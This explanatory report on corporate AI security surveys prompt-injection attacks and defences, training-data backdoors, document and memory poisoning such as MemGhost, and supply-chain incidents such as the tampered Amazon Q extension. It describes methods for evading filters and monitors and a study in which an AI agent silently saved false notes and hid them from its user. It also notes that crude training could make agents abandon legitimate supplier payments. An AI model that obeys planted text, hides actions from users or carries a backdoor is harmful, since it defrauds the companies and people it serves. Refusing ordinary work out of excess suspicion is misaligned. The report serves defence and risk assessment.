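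Teaching a model to refuse jailbreaks is easier than teaching an agent to resist hijacking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the model can decline the request. An agent reading a supplier's email has to ignore any instructions an attacker has planted there and still use the rest. He et al. warn that a crude reward can teach the agent to abandon any task in which something looks suspicious. An accounts-payable agent trained that way would resist fraud, but it would also leave legitimate suppliers unpaid whenever something in their emails looked suspicious.

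The training attacks also need variety. A study by He and colleagues compared two attacking programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model. PISmith hijacked the model in 69 percent of its training attempts, and RL-Hammer in 33 percent. Yet the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack afterward. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Both programs tended to find one trick and repeat it in new words, so training on thousands of their examples might protect a model against only that trick.

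PIPETTE instead rewards the attacking model for finding new kinds of trick. The team tested three of the resulting models on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 0 to 10 percent of the time, and the models remained about as useful as before. The team has not yet released its code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

Commercial models can have gaps in their training too. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report published with the model. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

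A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads what goes into an agent or comes out of it and blocks whatever looks like an attack. A company can add one to a model it cannot retrain. The drawback is false alarms. If a filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless messages, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would lose 100 of them daily, perhaps to stop a handful of attacks.

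How much filters help depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03 percent of single attempts, and on 2.09 percent with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. It also reports that for the older Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the breach rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. The two results differ in model, setting and number of attempts, but they suggest that a filter that stops most single attempts may do much less against someone who keeps trying.

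### Why fixed tests flattered twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

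In the team's automated attacks, a program wrote a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next one. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

Some of the defences only changed the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, much like the tags that Reddy and Gujral suggested after EchoLeak, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A typical successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not help.

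Training models to resist injections did no better. Fixed attacks had succeeded 2 percent of the time against one such model, Meta SecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time on the same benchmark.

The search also got past three of four filters more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. It could see whether the filter had flagged each text and how confident the filter was, an advantage few real attackers would have. One successful text claimed that company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain file. Like the EchoLeak email, it could pass for ordinary office writing.

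Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. The search got past MELON 76 percent of the time when given no information about how it worked. When given that information, the search produced texts that told the agent to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising, and it succeeded 95 percent of the time.

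Nasr and colleagues blame the original results on the way researchers had tested. They had often reused lists of attacks that worked on earlier models, and many had used similar attacks to design the defence, whereas a real attacker can write new ones. Even an adaptive test can't prove that a defence is sound, because it shows only that those particular attackers failed. On a selected set of cases, for example, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

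Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their results do not show how much effort a real thief would need. They still recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections Google found on the open web.

### Newer models and their developers' figures

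Recent models are harder to hijack. Damianakis and Psounis built an automated attacker, AUTOPI, that works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection and rewrites injections that fail. With up to 529 attempts at each of 97 AgentDojo tasks, it succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 on six, or 6.2 percent. Three rival attackers, including PIMiner, did no better with the attempts they had. A single fixed injection text had already succeeded on four of the 97. On the full set of 949 tasks with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, the best attacker succeeded on 84 percent.

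In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, PIMiner broke 40 percent of AgentDojo tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target. Damianakis and Psounis found a rate of about 5 percent with Claude Haiku 5.5, but the drop is not due to progress alone. The two teams used different selections of tasks. Damianakis and Psounis also ran all the attackers on open models of modest size, and a stronger attacking model might have broken more tasks. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because the attempts would have cost too much.

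An attacker can also miss a weakness by searching too widely. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40 percent of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, planting text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, it succeeded in 64 percent.

Anthropic's best-known recent figure comes from a replay of old attacks. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2 percent with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google both use a fixed set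 of attacks from the public competition for such tests. Anthropic warns in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security".

OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. It rewards GPT-Red for hijacking the defenders, and the defenders for resisting while finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of unfamiliar scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red also hijacked a real vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, getting it to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

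OpenAI then trains its commercial models on what GPT-Red finds. One attack, which plants a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time but succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it was trained against GPT-Red, and direct injections are not the main danger to an agent that reads mail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the later GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 percent robust to direct injections and 97.13 percent robust to indirect ones.

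OpenAI also reports scores above 97 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on several indirect injection benchmarks. Anthropic's comparison shows a 20.0 percent failure rate for the model, but it used different attacks and allowed 15 attempts. The two results could both be right, since a 1.5 percent failure rate per attempt would produce at least one failure about 20 percent of the time over 15 independent attempts.

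### Whether a company can rely on the model

Some people think the problem is close to solved, at least in certain products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a test in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who puts the success rate with several layers of defence at "~0". Attack success also fell from 5.5 to 2.0 percent between two successive models on the same benchmark, which gives them some reason to expect further improvement.

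Others hold that defences inside the model will never be enough. Dziemian and colleagues argue that attacks which work on so many models reveal a general weakness in how models follow instructions, so companies also need defences in the surrounding system. Cisco's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own tests. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved, and David C and Google's security staff hold similar views. PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have hijacked leading models from every provider in realistic business tasks.

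The optimists' best result, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, depends on added safeguards as well as the model. Without them, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the browser succeeded 3.70 percent of the time, according to The Space Lab. No attacks succeeded after Anthropic added probes that look for injections in what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3 percent, a test of 129 scenarios would find no successful attacks about one time in 20.

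Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many malicious texts an agent reads and how much each hijacking costs. Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and follows 0.2 percent of them, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 on old attacks. It would then be hijacked twice a year. If the attacker gets the maximum payment of $50,000 each time, the company loses $100,000 a year. To cut that to an average of $1,000 a year by improving the model, the developer would have to lower the rate to 0.002 percent.

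Such a rate would also be very hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident of it, a tester would need about 150,000 independent attempts with no successes. The Gray Swan participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. Even with enough attempts, the result would hold only for attackers like those in the test. A $500 payment limit would reduce the expected loss to the same $1,000 without changing the model.

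## Poisoned training data, documents and memory

The effect of hijacking an agent through an email normally ends with the task, because the next task starts with a fresh context window. An attacker who wants a longer effect has to put text where the agent will process it again. Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a model's training data, in the documents a company's AI system consults, or in an agent's memory, so that the content takes effect later. By the time a payment is misdirected, the company may have deleted the message that caused it.

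### Backdoors in training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone with a website can therefore write something that may end up in pretraining data. After pretraining, developers train the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

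A backdoor is behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd string of characters. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and used proportionally more text for the larger models. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of a real document, the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and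 several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor wrote gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor as well as the smallest model did, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant across model sizes. The same 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, are enough for both the smallest and the largest model, and they make up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If the attacker needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, he would have to plant about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. A developer gains no protection by adding clean data, and a larger collection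 gives the attacker more places to plant his documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found it in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for correct answers.

Anthropic points out in its own account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training set at all, not the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

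Gibberish output is a nuisance rather than a danger. The other backdoor the team tested in pretraining made a model switch from English to German. Only the fine-tuning experiments produced harmful behaviour, with models complying with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. That attack requires access to the developer's own fine-tuning data. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

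A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a dangerous backdoor would survive further training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

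The poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. On 10.5 percent of prompts with that string, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The other trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and with that trigger the agent did so on 92.7 percent of prompts. On a single try, the path trigger worked about half the time. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

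The path trigger is the more worrying of the two for a company because the victim's own folder names set it off, so the attacker never has to send anything. Presumably another company's name would work as well as Anthropic's.

These results don't show that 250 documents can plant a dangerous backdoor. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts within 32 tries. Those short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. So roughly the same amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish rarely produced the dangerous behaviour after clean training. The team didn't test the path trigger at this low dose, and it might have worked more often. At the higher dose, the backdoor also worked more often in larger models, and commercial models are far larger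 than 4 billion parameters.

Later training sometimes appears to remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, cut the success of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to near zero. The paper calls this "the appearance" of removal. The same kind of training barely weakened Hu and colleagues' backdoor, probably in part because their clean data covered safe conversation and had little to do with shell commands.

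A developer can look for poison in the data before training. Anthropic considers this an advantage for defenders, since the attacker has to plant the poison before they inspect the data. With prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker can study the defence before writing his text. But the most effective documents in the experiments by Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the malicious command as a routine step, which leaves a filter little to detect.

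Inspecting examples one by one can also miss a backdoor that the whole set teaches. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples might fail to teach a backdoor by itself, yet teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. Suppose a company trains a model on past invoice decisions, and a dishonest clerk has approved a few bad invoices that all carry the same odd reference code. If the model saw only those invoices, it might learn to approve everything. Adding hundreds of ordinary decisions, with bad invoices rejected, would teach it to approve bad invoices only when they carry the code.

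A company that buys access to a finished model can't do any of this, because it never sees the training data. It can only watch what the agent does. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, since any backdoor of this kind must eventually produce a command.

### Passages written to be retrieved

When a model answers questions from a company's document store, a search program usually picks the few passages closest in meaning to the question, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack.

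To exploit this, an attacker needs a passage that resembles the question and contains the answer he wants. Suppose he expects a clerk to ask which bank account the company uses for Harlow Packaging. He writes a short note that repeats the question in nearly the same words and then gives his own account number. The real number is in a long contract that is mostly about other things, so the search program may well rank his note above the contract. The note contains no instruction, so a filter for injected instructions is unlikely to block it.

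*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) built each planted passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to produce the false answer. In a collection of millions of texts, five such passages for each targeted question yielded the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time. A large collection offers little protection because the planted passages compete only with others on the same subject.

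That experiment started with the poison already in the store. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises such tests for assuming that an attacker can get it there. In a real company, that depends on what the store includes. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, Forcepoint lists shared documents, support tickets, chat messages, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge-base articles among the places where an agent may pick up planted text. Some of this material comes from outsiders, such as support tickets from customers and PDFs from suppliers. A store of personnel policies that only three people can edit is much harder for an outsider to poison.

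Newer measurements vary widely and come mostly from attacks on agent memory, which some products keep in a similar searchable database. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called Zombie Agents that works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would stop it. Zhang and colleagues needed only one email to plant a false note in a database called Mem0. The note entered the database unannounced and influenced a later answer in 85.7 percent of 56 cases. The agent itself had written the note, so this is only indirect evidence about shared documents.

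A planted passage has no effect until someone asks a question that leads the system to fetch it, which may take months. Once someone notices a wrong answer, though, the passage is much easier to find than a backdoor. If the company logs which passages the system fetches, staff can trace the answer to the planted passage, see who added it and delete it. Without such a log, they would have to search the store for a passage written to look like the others.

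### False memories

Users can add notes to an agent's memory by asking it to remember something. In many products the agent also chooses what to record, so anyone whose text it reads may be able to add notes too.

Suppose a single email from a thief leads the accounts-payable agent to record that a supplier has standing approval for payments to a new account. Even if the company deletes the email the next day, the note remains and can affect every later payment to that supplier, because it enters the context window whenever the supplier comes up. It appears there alongside notes that the company's own staff asked for, and the model can't tell them apart unless the wrapper records where each note came from.

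Companies already try something like this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in finance, health, legal services and other fields, and one sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

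This is closer to a direct injection than to a hidden passage in an email, because the model receives the text as the user's own request. A model trained not to follow instructions in web pages and tool results may still follow this text.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

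In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a more hostile attack, called MemGhost. They trained a model to write attack emails by testing it on a stand-in for a personal agent that reads its owner's email and keeps notes. They rewarded the model when an email got a false note into the agent's memory and the agent didn't mention it in its reply. The model could send only one email to the real target and got no feedback from it.

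An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the note, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it in a later session. When agents checked mail in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5 percent) against the open-source agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4 percent) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the mail check and could read the reply, the rates were lower, at 75.0 percent for OpenClaw and 48.2 percent for the Claude agent.

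A plain request to silently save the note never worked on either agent. On Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, the same request worked 78.6 percent of the time in the background, so attackers with no special skill may be able to compromise some companies' agents.

The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a false note from the tests, which said the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. It also points out that the tests began with the email already in the inbox. They therefore did not measure how many of the messages a spam filter might have stopped.

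Defences designed for prompt injection did poorly. A filter that inspects incoming text missed about 92 percent of the MemGhost emails. A monitor that reviews the agent's steps missed 93 percent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent of those on the Claude Code agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that such defences only partly cover memory poisoning. According to the paper, saving and recalling notes freely makes an agent better at long tasks but easier to poison.

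The delay also makes testing harder. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes their team's study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually or waited for a trigger, and these could pass checks that looked at one step at a time.

Checking the model's internal activity may work better. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which got false memories into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity. Given one poisoned and one clean example, the best classifier for each model rated the poisoned one more suspicious 93 to 99 percent of the time. A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't see this activity, so the vendor would have to run the check.

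The company can still read the notes its assistant has saved. Microsoft advises users to open the assistant's list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It advises security staff to search email and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search should find links from the advertisers Microsoft described, but it would miss a MemGhost email, which needs no link. Few people are likely to read through an agent's notes every week.

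### Which kind an ordinary company is likely to face

Of these three attacks, an ordinary company is most likely to face poisoned memory, provided its staff use assistants that keep notes. Businesses are already attempting it. It costs them almost nothing and only requires an employee to click a button. The harm so far is probably biased advice rather than theft, but that can still be expensive. If a planted recommendation led a company to overpay by 5 percent on $2 million of software, it would lose $100,000, and nobody would have reason to report a crime.

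Poisoned documents are a serious risk mainly where outsiders can add to the documents an AI system searches. If the system answers staff questions from support tickets, for example, any customer can add a poisoned document by submitting a ticket. If only employees can add documents, an attacker has to be an employee or take over an employee's account, and outdated documents will probably cause more wrong answers than poisoned ones.

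A backdoor in a purchased model is the least likely of the three attacks. The attacker must get text into another company's training data, wait months for the model to appear and hope that the right customers use it. The evidence that this can work comes from experiments, and the experiment that produced a dangerous agent at a high rate used about half a million documents. If it happened, every customer would be exposed at once, and none of them could find the cause alone.

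The risk is higher for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records. Its training set is small, and customers or contractors may have written much of it. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, so a company can't count on clean records from most customers to cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones.

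## Attacks through the software and credentials around the model

In the attacks described so far, a model processes misleading text, whether in an email, a stored note or its training data. But most of a corporate AI system is ordinary software, and an attacker who gets into that software may not need to deceive the model.

The accounts-payable agent would depend on at least four other parts. The application is the program that staff log in to. Its database may also hold the company's standing instructions to the model. Libraries are packages of other people's code that the developers build on. Add-ons and connectors give the agent new abilities and link it to the bank or the accounting system. Stored credentials let it into those systems. Companies get many of these parts from other firms, which exposes them to supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks that come through outside software or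 services.

### A tampered coding tool

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025), the extension had nearly one million installs. On 13 July 2025, someone using the name lkmanka58 added malicious code to the extension's public source repository.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains that the extension's build system used a GitHub token with too much access. An attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

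That code would have started Amazon Q on the programmer's computer and given it a prompt. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the prompt was an instruction to produce commands for wiping the machine and the user's cloud resources. The attacker did not need to write the deletion commands because the agent would have generated them. A filter on web pages and emails would not have blocked the prompt, since it came from the extension itself.

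A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Customers still had to update because the code remained in copies they had already installed.

The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider (2025). If that is true, the error may have been deliberate, but AWS's account does not establish whether it was. Ten days passed between the malicious commit and the bulletin, so a working version might have wiped many machines before Amazon warned anyone.

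### Access inherited from a chatbot

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without the user's password. Anyone who stole a customer's token could read whatever Drift could read.

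*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how a thief exported data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The data included user details and support cases, and the thief searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may not have lost data. The theft is confirmed, whereas no loss from hidden instructions has been confirmed so far.

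The same theft would have worked if Drift had been a plain contact form with the same token, so the case illustrates the danger of connecting one assistant to many systems more than any danger peculiar to AI. Google at first believed the thief had reached only Salesforce. On 28 August it reported that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

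Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google later disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Those measures stopped further theft through Drift, but each customer still had to search its stolen records for passwords and keys and replace any it found. Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the thief obtained the tokens.

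### A compromised library

LiteLLM is a widely used package that lets developers use hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. The company's chief executive and technology chief give more detail, which they describe as their present understanding (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, also list their own mistakes):

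1. Attackers had already compromised Trivy in a separate incident.
2. LiteLLM's build system ran the compromised scanner. The developers had not pinned Trivy, meaning that they had not fixed the exact version to use.
3. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used these credentials to upload their own versions straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who inspected it there would have found nothing wrong.
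5. The malicious versions searched the computers they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's.

A program that connects to many models and services needs keys for them, so one malicious package can expose many keys at once. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. Some of those users may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and connectors can install it automatically as one of their components.

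Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) lists the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day, which is the safest cutoff for a company deciding whether to replace its keys.

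FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

LiteLLM does not say how many companies lost credentials. Users of its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were not affected because the image uses pinned versions. The company removed the bad packages, replaced its credentials and stopped all releases. On 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt system that keeps the build steps separate. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages, which gives others time to notice an attack but also delays security fixes.

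### Lilli and the instructions in its database

McKinsey's consultants use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and draft their work. On 28 February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall had its AI agent attack Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

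CodeWall's agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's developers had protected the search terms with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the program also inserted the names of the data fields directly into the database command, and the sender of a request could choose those names. The agent put SQL there and used the database's error messages to refine its attempts until the database returned real data.

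CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and a list of 728,000 files. It also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. CodeWall did not report changing the prompts, but says an attacker could have done so with a single request.

An attacker with the same access to the accounts-payable agent's database could delete the word "approved" from the instruction to pay any invoice that matches an approved order. The agent would then correctly follow its instructions and pay invoices for orders that nobody has approved. Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above other text would not prevent this, because the model receives the altered text as the operator's instructions. The usual review of code changes would also miss the edit, because no program code has changed.

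CodeWall also says that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". That is not always true, because a company can set its database to record every change, or keep a version history of its prompts as it does with code. Whether Lilli had such records is not public.

CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey (2026) says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk".

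These accounts conflict less than they seem to. McKinsey says it found no evidence that anyone accessed client data, which leaves open whether anyone could have. CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm each flaw. They do appear to disagree about the files, since CodeWall says the database included direct download addresses for them. McKinsey has not published the forensic report, and CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so neither is a neutral source. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended his company's article before publication, which would make large errors in it less likely.

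The attack cost $20 in model usage, according to the founder, and McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years. The Stack also quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, who calls the flaws "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system". He is right that CodeWall got in through ordinary application flaws, but he adds that the writable prompts created a further danger that most security frameworks don't cover.

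### Add-ons written in plain language

Developers can extend many agents with skills, which are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that when an agent uses a skill, it loads the instructions into its context window, which may tell it to run the scripts with its own privileges. A malicious author can therefore hide an attack in the code or write it into the instructions. The second method resembles prompt injection, except that the user installed the text on purpose.

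Most skills come from public registries with few barriers to publication. On ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, at first anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, disclosed in February 2026, in which attackers gave malicious skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. Investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

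That total is hard to reconcile with an audit from the same week. In a technical report from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found critical problems in only 534 of 3,984 skills. They counted each skill once, regardless of how many versions it had, while the larger total may include repeats.

Other audits covered far more skills but counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for any weakness and could not distinguish malicious skills from careless ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake credentials and observed what the skills did. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) combined automated tests with manual review. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, reported the registry's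 own automated verdicts.

| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any weakness, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical problem | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | Malicious, confirmed by tests and review | 0.95% |
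| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.31% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour observed in a test | 0.16% |

The lowest figure is a lower bound because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and could miss attacks. When Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked a sample of the suspicious skills that had passed, 1.9 percent turned out to be attacks. That rate across all 4,130 such skills would add about 80 to the 157 they had confirmed. The true number could be higher, since most of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the test.

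Two large audits confirmed by testing that some skills were malicious. At the rates they found, a company whose staff made 1,000 random installations from these registries would pick up about two to ten malicious skills. But people don't choose skills at random, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh. They also warn that download counts can be inflated, as ClawHavoc showed. None of the audits establishes how many companies installed a malicious skill or lost anything through one.

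Skills are harder to inspect than ordinary software packages because their instructions are written in plain language. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2 percent of the weaknesses in the malicious skills they confirmed were in the instruction files, where a scanner built to examine code may miss them. One of the skills, called "email", secretly copied every message to the attacker.

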